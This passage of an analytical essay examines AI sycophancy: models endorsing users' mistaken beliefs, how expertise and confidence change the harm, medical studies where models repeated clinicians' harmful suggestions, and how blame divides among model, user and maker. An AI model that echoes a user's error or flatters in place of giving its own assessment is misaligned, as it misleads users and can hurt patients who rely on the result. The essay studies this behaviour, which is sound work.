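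Few experiments with sycophantic models have compared users by expertise, confidence or stakes. Many more have given people wrong advice from an AI that was never told their opinion. Those experiments show how well different people resist an AI that wrongly disagrees with them, but reveal much less about what the same people do when a model endorses their mistake.

### Being right and recognising bad advice

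Experts might be right more often before they consult a model, and they might also be better at telling good advice from bad. In the worked example, these two differences have opposite effects on the harm, so "experts are safer" is too simple a summary.

Suppose some experts start right on 90% of questions and use the same two models as before. The number of wrong final judgements per 1,000 questions then depends on how the experts handle advice:

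| How the experts handle advice | Independent model | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 60% of right answers against wrong advice, accept 60% of right advice | 124 | 75 |
| Keep 90% of right answers against wrong advice, accept 60% of right advice | 70 | 70 |
| Keep 90% of right answers against wrong advice, accept 90% of right advice | 46 | 54 |

As before, experts whose only advantage is being right more often do better with the sycophantic model. Experts who can also recognise a bad objection don't need the model to withhold it, so sycophancy mainly deprives them of corrections. Researchers studying whether sycophancy harms experts therefore have to measure both how often the experts are right and how well they recognise bad objections. Years of experience are a poor substitute for either measure.

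### Expertise in studies of sycophancy

Bo and colleagues recruited novices because novices are likely to have misconceptions for a chatbot to endorse. That is a sensible way to find an effect, but a study of novices alone can't show that experts would have escaped it. (The heavier chatbot users in that study seemed to hold up better, but practice with chatbots isn't knowledge of the subject.)

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (An, 2025) argues that expertise decides the outcome. Experts use a model's deference to steer it toward better work, while novices steer it toward their own errors. This is a hypothesis based on other people's research and informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company. It seems to assume that the expert is right, but an expert who is wrong can steer a deferential model just as effectively and may phrase the mistake more persuasively.

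The evidence is better on how the user's knowledge changes what the model says. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published medical cases to 21 configurations of eight models. Each model saw a case alone, then with a simulated doctor's notes. Expert notes listed the right diagnosis among several possibilities, while misleading notes left it out, as an inexperienced doctor might. The expert notes made models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the right diagnosis in their own list. The misleading notes made them 5.4 points less likely on average, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less likely.

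The models therefore gave their best advice to doctors who already had the answer. Lopez and colleagues note that some of the improvement was probably copying, although they had told the models to do their own analysis. A doctor who gets their own diagnosis back learns nothing, but may well count it as a second opinion. The loss from misleading notes is smaller than this improvement, but it falls on the doctors who needed help. The simulations involved no real doctors, so they show how the advice changed but not how doctors would use it.

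Conlon and Schwardmann roughly compare people who did and didn't understand the task. Before each decision, participants answered two questions about the instructions, and in 9.3% of cases got at least one wrong. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between opposite leanings by 0.36 standard deviations in those cases and by 0.19 in the rest. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). If it is real, people who understand a task least may gain the most from a mildly sycophantic chatbot, presumably because they have the most to learn from it. They could still lose the most when a developer makes that chatbot more agreeable.

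### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical researchers have studied expertise for longer, though with AI systems that don't adapt to the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the damage, but the very experienced readers were still wrong in more than half of these cases.

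Experts have resisted incorrect AI advice better in more recent studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with an AI's markings and once without. On half the scans, the AI had marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in an artery).

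This study comes close to separating the two abilities, because all the groups judged those harmless spots about equally well without the AI. Inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of their ratings, moderately experienced readers in 60%, and very experienced readers in 63%. When the AI raised false alarms, the inexperienced group fell to 23%. The moderately experienced group fell to 47%, but that change wasn't significant. The very experienced group stayed at 63%, so their advantage was in resisting the bad advice.

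But there were only three readers at each level, and deference also helped the inexperienced ones. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it, whereas the very experienced readers had little room to improve.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast among 20 trainee radiologists. The trainees read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. The researchers made the estimate right in one version of each report and badly wrong in the other. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a right estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For trainees in their fourth or fifth year, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Nobody worked without an estimate, so the early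 trainees' 32-point drop combines the harm done by wrong estimates with the loss of help from right ones.

The advanced trainees could evidently tell the right estimates from the wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the early trainees. But the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so they would have looked odd to anyone who knew the subject. A sycophantic model repeats the expert's own mistakes, which won't look odd to the expert. People who can spot an implausible objection may be no better than others at noticing when a model endorses a plausible mistake, and none of these experiments tested whether they are.

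Resistance to wrong advice can also come from reluctance to take any advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The radiographers also trusted the AI less, and the study suggests this may have anchored them to their first decision. In the worked example, such anchoring would raise r, the chance of keeping a right answer, and lower s, the chance of accepting a correction.

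Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer, which cited passages from medical texts. The doctors were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time after seeing the model's answer. They accepted right advice 64.3% of the time when their own answer had been wrong, and rejected wrong advice 64.6% of the time when their own answer had been right. Both figures are close to the 60% in the worked example, although 20 of the doctors had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. The paper reports these rates for the whole group, so they don't show whether the most experienced doctors were better at telling good advice from bad.

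When the model was wrong, the doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. The doctors rated the citations themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, an expert could find it hard to resist a model that looked for sources to support whatever the expert had said.

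In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctor and the model were both wrong in 44 cases, and the doctors corrected none of them. The model may have chosen a different wrong answer from the doctor's in some of these cases, so it may not have confirmed the doctor's error every time. But the experts in this study never corrected a wrong answer unless the model gave the right one.

Experts may check an AI's output more than less experienced people do. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics used a program that let them look up the evidence behind its predictions. Senior clinicians looked up the evidence more actively than junior ones, often to challenge the program's logic. But the clinicians were about as accurate with the program as without it, so the study gives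 no evidence that this extra checking prevented errors.

Less experienced people also have more to gain from good advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, support from a language model raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. Expert specialists already scored near the top and did not improve significantly. Non-specialists would presumably lose the most if a sycophantic model withheld advice this good, though the study did not test such a model.

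Many of these experiments also contain far more wrong advice than doctors normally see. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial with a generally accurate AI, pathologists did worse because they adopted the AI's errors in only 12 observations (0.2%). But a low overall error rate is less reassuring with a sycophantic model, because its errors are concentrated among users who are already wrong.

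### Skill at the task and skill at using AI

The quiz tournament in Gor and colleagues' May 2026 study allows a more direct test, because the researchers could score how much a team knew separately from how well it used the AI agents' answers.

Knowing more did not predict using AI better. Teams of middling skill best balanced accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. At least one strong team rejected too many right answers, and at least one weak team accepted too many wrong ones. The pattern is loose because there were only nine teams. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the best players. The main text describes high-skill teams as especially prone to sticking with a wrong answer once an AI agreed with it, while an appendix describes high-skill players as better calibrated than low-skill ones.

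When one agent had endorsed a team's wrong answer, the team under-relied in 64.5% of cases, but there were only 31 such cases, too few to compare strong and weak teams reliably. The agents answered without deferring to the team, so they agreed with it by coincidence, not out of sycophancy. A sycophantic agent would have endorsed wrong answers much more often.

### Confidence before the conversation

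The same 31 cases suggest that confidence matters a great deal. Teams that had been confident in their wrong answer failed to take the right one in 17 of 21 cases, compared with 3 of 10 for teams that had been unsure. Confidence alone didn't make teams stubborn, though. When neither agent backed a confident team's wrong answer, the team failed to take an available right answer only 8.3% of the time. The teams seem to have been willing to give up a confident mistake until something agreed with it. (The questions on which an agent made the same mistake as the team may also have been more misleading.)

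Users can also change the advice itself by saying how confident they are. Lopez and colleagues tested this by adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the simulated doctor's notes. Without the statement, misleading notes lowered GPT-5's rate of including the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1% when it used no extended reasoning. Adding the statement removed this loss. It also helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three models kept the benefit of expert notes.

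This is useful because anyone can add a sentence admitting doubt, whether or not they feel unsure. But people who are confidently wrong have the least reason to think of it. The experiment compared admitting doubt with saying nothing about it, so it doesn't show whether a boastful user would get even worse advice than a neutral one.

When a sycophantic model withholds a correction, it harms only the users who would have accepted it. Users who are confident and wrong get fewer corrections, but they are also less likely to listen to them, so they aren't necessarily harmed most. In the worked example, the sycophantic model offers 27 fewer corrections than the independent one for every 100 users who start wrong. If users accept 20% of corrections, about 5 fewer of them end up with the right answer. If they accept 90%, about 24 fewer do. The users harmed most are sure enough of a theory to tell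 the model about it, but would have changed their minds if it had disagreed. The confident quiz teams seem to have been like this.

### Confidence that the conversation produces

A user's confidence after a conversation is an outcome, so researchers shouldn't treat it as a trait of the user. In the study by Naveed and Fain, the least sycophantic assistant most often lowered users' confidence, while agreement raised it in several other experiments.

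In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and could then revise their ratings. They gave various reasons for changing a classification, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The study suggests that these changes in confidence may be passive reassurance, without a second look at the image. Agreement from a sycophantic model would mostly produce changes of this kind, since it gives the user little reason to look again.

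In a long conversation, cause and effect are harder to separate. A user who becomes more confident after one reply may state their view more firmly in the next message, and the model may then be more likely to agree. A researcher who finds in chat logs that confident users get more agreement can't tell whether the confidence or the agreement came first.

*AI Sycophancy*, by LaMontagne, describes a three-stage project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), run by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo. The researchers first measure how sycophantic the leading models are, then test how far people's opinions shift when they use AI tools set to different levels of sycophancy, and finally examine the quality of people's decisions. They separate "numerical" sycophancy, where the model moves its answer toward the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance.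 They vary both, and ask people how confident they are at the start and how far they recognise the sycophancy. LaMontagne describes the experiment as under way and gives no results.

The researchers hope to find the level of sycophancy that suits each user. An unsure new employee might benefit from more encouragement, for example, while an experienced manager might prefer just the facts. That seems reasonable for verbal sycophancy, but numerical sycophancy would probably be bad for the new employee, who is more likely to start with a wrong answer and have the model move toward it. To test this, the researchers would need to record whether each person's first answer was right and how sure they were of it.

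### Whether stakes change behaviour

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* argues that the harm is greater in high-stakes settings, citing evidence that sycophantic models generated more false medical information when they deferred to users. This shows that sycophancy occurs where mistakes could be serious, but not whether people defer more or less when they have more to lose.

Finding that out would require an experiment that keeps the task and the model the same and changes only the consequences of a mistake. None of the user experiments described so far did this. Conlon and Schwardmann paid people for many of their decisions, such as $3 for correctly revising a probability, but did not compare payoffs of different sizes.

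*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that could be adapted to study stakes. In it, 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures, then bid for the chance to use it. Each success earned 50 cents. People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure and 21 cents after seeing five. The reward was always the same, so the experiment didn't test the effect of stakes. But a researcher could easily raise the reward for some participants and replace the diagram tool with a sycophantic adviser.

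Until someone does, we have only rough substitutes. The trainees in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study were not significantly less likely to follow a wrong estimate when the case was malignant, even though missing a cancer is worse than worrying about a harmless lump. Among the early trainees, wrong estimates reduced the share of right decisions from 92% to 48% for malignant cases and from 76% to 48% for benign ones. However, all the patients were invented, so nobody's health depended on the answer.

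Real consequences may also make people defer to an AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy, even when it hasn't persuaded them. Two of Kim and colleagues' radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal repercussions.

Lopez and colleagues found that the models were somewhat more careful with dangerous suggestions. Doctors had graded the harmful next steps in the misleading notes by how badly they might hurt a patient. Across the 21 configurations, models repeated an average of 58% of the mildly harmful steps at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 32% of those that could cause death. They repeated 22% of the mildly harmful steps and 5% of the potentially fatal ones in more than half of the attempts. This caution varied widely between models, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially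 fatal steps at least once.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

Even if stakes change nobody's behaviour, they change which model is better. The worked example has so far counted every wrong final judgement equally. For the experts who start right 90% of the time, and who handle advice no better than anyone else, the errors per 1,000 questions divide as follows:

| | Independent model | Sycophantic model |
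|---|---|---|
| First mistakes left uncorrected (out of 100) | 52 | 68.2 |
| Right answers dropped for wrong advice (out of 900) | 72 | 7.2 |
| All wrong final judgements | 124 | 75.4 |
| Total cost if an uncorrected mistake costs 4 times as much as a dropped right answer | 280 | 280 |
| Total cost if it costs 10 times as much | 592 | 689.2 |

These experts make far fewer errors in total with the sycophantic model, but it leaves 68.2% of their initial mistakes uncorrected, compared with 52% for the independent model. It prevents 64.8 errors introduced by bad advice and leaves 16.2 more mistakes uncorrected, a ratio of four to one. The sycophantic model is therefore worse even for experts if an uncorrected mistake does more than four times as much harm as an error introduced by bad advice.

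The threshold depends on the experts' abilities. It is about 1.8 if they are initially right 80% of the time and about 8.4 if they are initially right 95% of the time. If they are initially right 90% of the time and keep 90% of their right answers when given wrong advice, it falls to 1, and any extra harm from an uncorrected mistake makes the sycophantic model the worse one.

Whether a fourfold difference is realistic depends on the work. Kim and colleagues' radiologists overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm was worse than raising a false alarm. If a radiologist's own mistakes are mostly missed aneurysms, and the AI's bad objections mostly lead to an unnecessary scan, an uncorrected mistake could easily do more than four times as much harm as a bad objection. The reverse could be true in other work. If bad advice mainly persuades doctors to dismiss tumours they had correctly identified,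 an AI that rarely disagrees with them looks even better.

A study that reports only joint accuracy can't settle this, because it adds the two kinds of error together. Reporting them separately would let a hospital weigh each kind by the harm it would cause there, which neither the researchers nor the model's developer is likely to know.

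## Dividing an error between the model and the person

A hospital that has counted its confirmed errors still has to decide whether to replace the model, train its doctors to use advice differently, or ask the model's maker to pay for the damage. Each choice depends on whose error it was, and people who argue about that are often asking different questions.

### Cause, fault and prevention

The student P5 wasted a session after a chatbot endorsed their mistaken theory about a faulty program. The causes of this failure are the things that would have had to be different for P5 to succeed. They include P5's theory, the chatbot's endorsement, and the researchers' instructions that it endorse whatever the student believed.

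People are at fault only if they failed to meet a standard. P5 was a novice, and nobody expects novices to have sound theories. The chatbot followed its instructions, and it is doubtful that a chatbot can be at fault at all. The "model's share" of an error below means the part that a different model would have removed, and any blame for that part belongs to the people who built the model or wrote its instructions. A company that sold such a chatbot as a tutor would clearly be at fault, but researchers running an experiment are in a different position.

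We can also ask who could have prevented the failure with the least effort. Deleting the instruction to agree would have taken a minute. It would have been just as easy for P5 to ask an open question about what was wrong with the program, but only if P5 knew that this helps.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses a medical example to distinguish cause from blame. A doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor caused the death, but perhaps isn't to blame if they didn't know of the danger. Halpern adds that a court may care less about what the doctor knew than about what they should have known.

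Cost matters to blame as well. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe a formula that compares what someone did with an alternative:

blame = reduction in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost) ÷ N,

where N sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose N is 20 minutes, and a user skipped a ten-minute check that would certainly have caught a mistake. The user's blame is 0.5, compared with 1 if the check had cost nothing.

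### Replacing one part at a time

A researcher can study causes by replacing one part of the pair, leaving the other alone and measuring how joint accuracy changes. In the worked example, the novices use the sycophantic model, their initial answers are correct on 30% of questions, and they accept correct advice 60% of the time. We can give them the independent model, raise their acceptance of correct advice to 90%, or do both.

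| Joint accuracy when 30% of users start right | Users accept 60% of right advice | Users accept 90% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic model | 52.0% | 63.2% |
| Independent model | 61.2% | 78.0% |

Replacing only the sycophantic model gains 9.2 points, and improving only the users gains 11.1. Doing both gains 26.0, which is 5.7 more than the two separate gains combined. The extra 5.7 points come from questions where the sycophantic model would have withheld a correction that the original users would have refused anyway. Fixing those answers takes both changes, so the extra gain can't be attributed to the model or the users alone.

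The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can still divide the joint gain between the model and the users. We make the two changes one at a time, in both orders, and average what each one adds. Replacing the model adds 9.2 points if it comes first and 14.8 if it comes second, an average of about 12.0. Improving the users adds 11.1 points if it comes first and 16.8 if it comes second, an average of about 14.0.

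Friedenberg and Halpern recommend this method for dividing blame within a group. They require that the shares add up to the whole, that swapping the parties' names doesn't change the shares, and that a party whose contribution grows in every combination never gets a smaller share. The Shapley value is the only division that meets all three conditions. They also report an objection from the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients, so no ingredient has a definite share of it. Cooper seems right about the 5.7 points. The method gives each side half of them because there are two sides, without evidence that each produced half. A researcher should therefore publish all four accuracies and leave the split to people who need a single figure, such as a court dividing damages.

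The split also depends on what replaces each part.

| Replacement model | Replacement user | Model's share, in points | Users' share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Accepts 90% of right advice | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Independent | Accepts 70% of right advice | 10.1 | 4.7 |
| Always right | Accepts 90% of right advice | 24.9 | 16.1 |
| Independent | Accepts 90% of right advice and catches half of confirmed mistakes | 7.3 | 25.7 |

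In the last row, users check answers even when the model agrees with them. The calculation assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The users' share nearly doubles, and the surplus becomes negative because a careful user and an independent model catch some of the same mistakes. The separate gains of 9.2 and 27.6 points therefore add up to more than the joint gain of 33.0.

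Somebody therefore has to decide what to expect of users before calculating each share of the loss, and that decision is a judgement about fault. We would attribute most of the loss to novices if we expected them to check everything, but to the model if we expected them only to be a little more receptive to corrections.

The overall split also understates the model's share of the errors that come from sycophancy. Per 1,000 questions, the sycophantic model confirms 329 of the novices' mistakes and the independent model confirms 140. If the 140 are among the 329, sycophancy accounts for the other 189. Making users more receptive corrects none of these 189 by itself, because the sycophantic model offers no correction to accept. Replacing the model alone corrects 113, and making both changes corrects 170. The Shapley split is 142 for the model and 28 for the users, so the model's share is 83%,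 compared with 46% for the whole loss.

All this assumes that users behave the same way with both models. If Amin and colleagues are right that people follow a model more when it has agreed with them, replacing the model also changes how users behave. Suppose the novices accepted only 45% of the independent model's correct advice because it contradicted them so often. Joint accuracy would then be 52.8%, and nearly all of the 9.2-point gain would disappear. Researchers can't calculate this effect from separate tests of the model and the user, so they have to test real people with both models.

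### How well the person used the advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide a pair's losses differently. They imagine a perfectly rational chooser who sees the person's own answer and the AI's, and has to pick one. They then compare this chooser's score with the real person's. Part of the gap comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the rest from following it on the wrong questions. To separate them, Guo and colleagues work out what the rational chooser would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did:

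reliance loss = (best score − best score at the person's rate of following) ÷ Δ;

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's rate of following − person's actual score) ÷ Δ.

Δ is the rational chooser's advantage over the better of two simple policies, always trusting the AI and always trusting the person.

Separating how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it can change what a researcher tries to fix. In an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explaining the AI's answers didn't improve the results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this worsened their results only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its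 advice on the wrong questions, so teaching people to trust it less would have achieved little.

However, this method gives a misleading result when the model is sycophantic. In the novice example, a rational chooser who always recognises the right answer when either side has it would score 86.0% with the independent model. The novices score 61.2%, a loss of 24.8 percentage points. With the sycophantic model, the rational chooser would score 67.1% and the novices score 52.0%, a loss of only 15.1 points. The novices follow the same rules with both models and get more answers wrong with the sycophantic one, but the smaller loss makes them appear to use it better.

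When the AI confirms a person's error, the rational chooser has two copies of the same wrong answer. This lowers the best possible score, so it isn't counted as a loss. Guo and colleagues define reliance only for cases where the person and the AI disagree, and their framework divides the person's loss into two parts but doesn't try to measure the model's. A researcher could add the model's part by counting the fall in the best score, from 86.0% to 67.1%, as the loss due to sycophancy.

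### When the advice is the user's own opinion

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted to know how much a human contributes to a decision made with a machine. One of their examples is an operator who approves targets that an autonomous weapon has selected. They define the human's share as

H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z),

where Z is the final action, Y is everything the machine did, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the machine's output tells us nothing about the final action, the human's share is 1. If the output tells us exactly what the action will be, the share is 0.

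This is sensible for a machine with its own sensors, and Douer and Meyer assume in their weapon example that the human and the machine observe uncorrelated features of the world. A sycophantic chatbot violates that assumption, and the more it copies its users, the less responsible they appear. Suppose it repeats whatever the user says, and the user keeps that answer. The chatbot's output predicts the decision perfectly, so the user's share is 0, although the user's guess determined the decision. In the novice example, if both possible answers are equally likely to be right, the human share falls from 0.83 with the independent model to 0.61 with the sycophantic one.

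*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two scores for a single past event. In its example, an operator ignores a warning that turns out to be correct. The warning alone implied a 72% chance of a real problem, the operator's own observations implied 1%, and the two together implied 8%. The first score is the operator's share of the information behind the decision, which is 79% because the combined figure is much closer to the operator's than to the warning's. The second score measures how reasonable the action was, given what the operator knew. Ignoring the warning was the best choice when the chance of a problem was only 8%, so it gets the top score of 1 despite the bad outcome.

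The share of information is little help in dividing a confirmed error between the model and the person. If the user's own evidence and the model's advice imply exactly the same probabilities, the share is one half, even if the model got its opinion from the user.

The score for reasonableness is more useful because it reflects what the user had reason to believe about the model, which can make the same conduct reasonable or careless. Suppose a user is 60% sure of one of two possible answers, and the model agrees with them. A mistake would mean a loss of 10 units, and a check that always finds the truth means a loss of 2. If the user believes the model is an independent adviser that is right 80% of the time, its agreement raises their confidence to 86%. Skipping the check then has an expected loss of 1.4, less than the loss from checking, so skipping it scores 1. If the user knows that the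 model agrees with everybody, their confidence stays at 60%, the expected loss from skipping is 4, and skipping scores about 0.14, though the exact figure depends on the units.

### Whether the agreement made a difference

Courts often use the "but-for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. We can apply this test to the novices' 329 confirmed errors. The independent model would also have confirmed 140 of them. In 76 of the other 189 cases, the user would have rejected its correction. So sycophancy caused the remaining 113 errors, or 34%. Rerunning the model without the user's opinion would identify the 140, but a transcript doesn't show in which of the other 189 cases the user would have accepted a correction.

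This uncertainty has legal consequences. Douer and Meyer explain that in civil cases, a claimant generally gets full damages by showing that something was more likely than not the cause, and otherwise gets nothing. With a probability of 34%, all 329 users would lose. A user who could show that the model would have given the right answer if it hadn't been given their opinion would win, because the probability would then be 60%. Some courts instead divide damages in proportion to each party's contribution, which avoids such a sharp cut-off but requires an agreed way to measure the contributions.

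The but-for test also gives odd results when two causes would each have been enough. Halpern's example is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned the forest, so neither passes the test. A similar problem arises when a user would have refused a correction, because the model's agreement and the user's stubbornness would each have preserved the mistake.

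Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* handles this by giving each cause a degree of responsibility of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the election, so each voter's degree is 1/6. For the stubborn user, one other thing would have to change before the outcome depended on either the model's agreement or the user's stubbornness, so each has a degree of 1/2. If the user would have listened, the agreement has a degree of 1. The original mistake has a degree of 1 in both cases, because without it the model would have had nothing to confirm.

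These degrees need not add up to 1, so they don't divide an error the way the Shapley value does. They also depend on which events we include. The model never objected, so the user's stubbornness was never tested, and we might decide that it caused nothing. Halpern accepts that there may be no single right description of the causes, and regards this as an advantage because it shows people what they are really disagreeing about.

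The model turns the original mistake into advice, so part of the mistake's effect passes through the model. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' later actions from the part that passes through changes in the environment. Its example is a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient over time. Applying this method to a long conversation could show how much damage a user's first message did by changing the chatbot's replies.

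In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) first ask whether the human would have made the same error alone. If not, they call the error avoidable and hold the AI and its designers responsible. If so, they call it inevitable. They tested this on chest X-rays, with a weaker neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The AI decided the cases it was confident about and was supposed to pass the rest to the stand-in. It made 73 avoidable errors, and it had passed on only 2 of the 85 cases that ended in inevitable errors.

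Under this scheme, an error is "inevitable" if the person would have done no better without the model, and an inevitable error belongs to the human if the human made the final decision. A confirmed error is inevitable almost by definition, because the person was already wrong before consulting the model. The scheme would therefore excuse the makers of sycophantic chatbots from nearly every confirmed error. That is the wrong result if the same model would have corrected the user had it not known their opinion.

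But Qi and colleagues also hold the AI and its designers responsible for an inevitable error if the AI failed to pass the decision to a person, even though doing so would have changed nothing. They argue that a responsible AI should ask for help when it might be useful, whatever the result. A similar standard for chatbots would require a model to tell users when it has no grounds of its own for agreeing with them. If the model didn't, its maker would be at fault even if the user would have ignored the warning.

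### How people assign the blame

Legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense, as Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, so ordinary opinion matters here. They had people read about an AI that hacks bank accounts. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the accounts, people rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the AI's blame fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87.

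That last scenario is the closest to a confirmed error, since the bad idea came from the user and the AI went along with it. It suggests that people would mostly blame the user. However, the user in the story meant to commit a crime, whereas someone with a mistaken diagnosis means no harm. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer in another version of the story, people rated the developer as an important cause, and the user's rating fell but the AI's did not. A survey that asks only about the user and the AI may therefore exaggerate the user's part.

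People also seem to hold humans more responsible when their partner is an AI. For *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues asked 1,801 people about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loan applications, without saying which member had caused it. People assigned 7 to 14 more points out of 100 to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another person. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers' explanation is that people see an AI as having less freedom to act otherwise. (They did not register their predictions in advance.)

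Following advice only partly excuses a person, whether the advice comes from a human or an AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) measured responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser). When people had followed advice to act selfishly, the average rating was 38 for a human adviser and 36 for an AI. However, *Intelligence brings responsibility* found that people held a human user less responsible for an outcome when an AI assistant was active than when it was switched off. They also praised the assistant more for preventing an accident than they blamed it for causing one.

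These judgements seem to depend on how much freedom people think each party had. They don't show how people would judge a user whose adviser had repeated the user's own mistake. A researcher could find out by describing a confirmed error to two groups and telling only one of them that the model would have given the right answer if it hadn't known the user's opinion.

Users may not be able to report their own share of an error accurately, because someone who is wrong about where an idea came from will also misjudge that share. The essay *Dead Cognitions* (2026) describes models that do much of the thinking and then credit the user with the result, and it argues that people gradually lose the ability to judge what they contributed. P5 made the opposite mistake, taking their own guess for the chatbot's independent opinion.

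### Who should answer for it

The strongest reason for holding the maker responsible is that users can't see the echo, because they never see the reply they would have got if they had said the opposite. Anyone can ask again with the opposite slant, and some people do, but they have to suspect a problem first. Most of the students Bo and colleagues studied did not, and the training in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* didn't stop users' errors from coming back as advice. An employer can do more, for example by buying software that puts every question to the model a second time without the employee's opinion.

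A maker can also protect every user with one change, which no single user can do. Replacing the model gives the novices 92 more right answers per 1,000 questions without any effort on their part. One objection is that no single change suits everybody, since the independent model led some experts to abandon right answers. That is a reason to make models express doubt when they disagree, but hardly one to let them repeat users' mistakes. Makers can also object that customers will leave for a more agreeable rival. Cheng and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, because the feature that causes the harm also keeps people coming back. It explains why a company might hesitate to act alone, and it is a good argument for holding all companies to the same standard, but it doesn't show that users should bear the loss.

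Many users like agreement, and their approval helps train the models, so they are often held partly responsible for the result. But someone who enjoys a friendly tone hasn't asked for false information. As for training, Friedenberg and Halpern discuss 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish and concludes that their own catch makes no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern argue that the group is to blame if its members could easily have coordinated, and hardly to blame if they couldn't. People who click a thumbs-up button have no practical way to coordinate, while the company that collects the clicks can decide what to do with all of them. A user who orders a chatbot never to disagree, or keeps pushing until it gives in, has much less of an excuse, because they know they caused the agreement.

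A better argument is that some people have a duty to check. A doctor who signs a diagnosis takes responsibility for it, and a chatbot's agreement doesn't change that. Checking also catches mistakes that a less sycophantic model would not prevent. Of the novices' 329 confirmed errors, 140 would still occur with the independent model, and its maker could prevent them only by making it more accurate.

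A duty to check is fair only if the person has the time and means to do it. Douer and Meyer warn that system designers often keep a human in the process to deal with unexpected events, even when that person may be unable to cope with them. The human may then serve as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails. The check also has to be independent of the first answer. For example, a doctor would need to show the scan to a colleague without mentioning the chatbot's diagnosis, rather than ask the same chatbot again in the same conversation.

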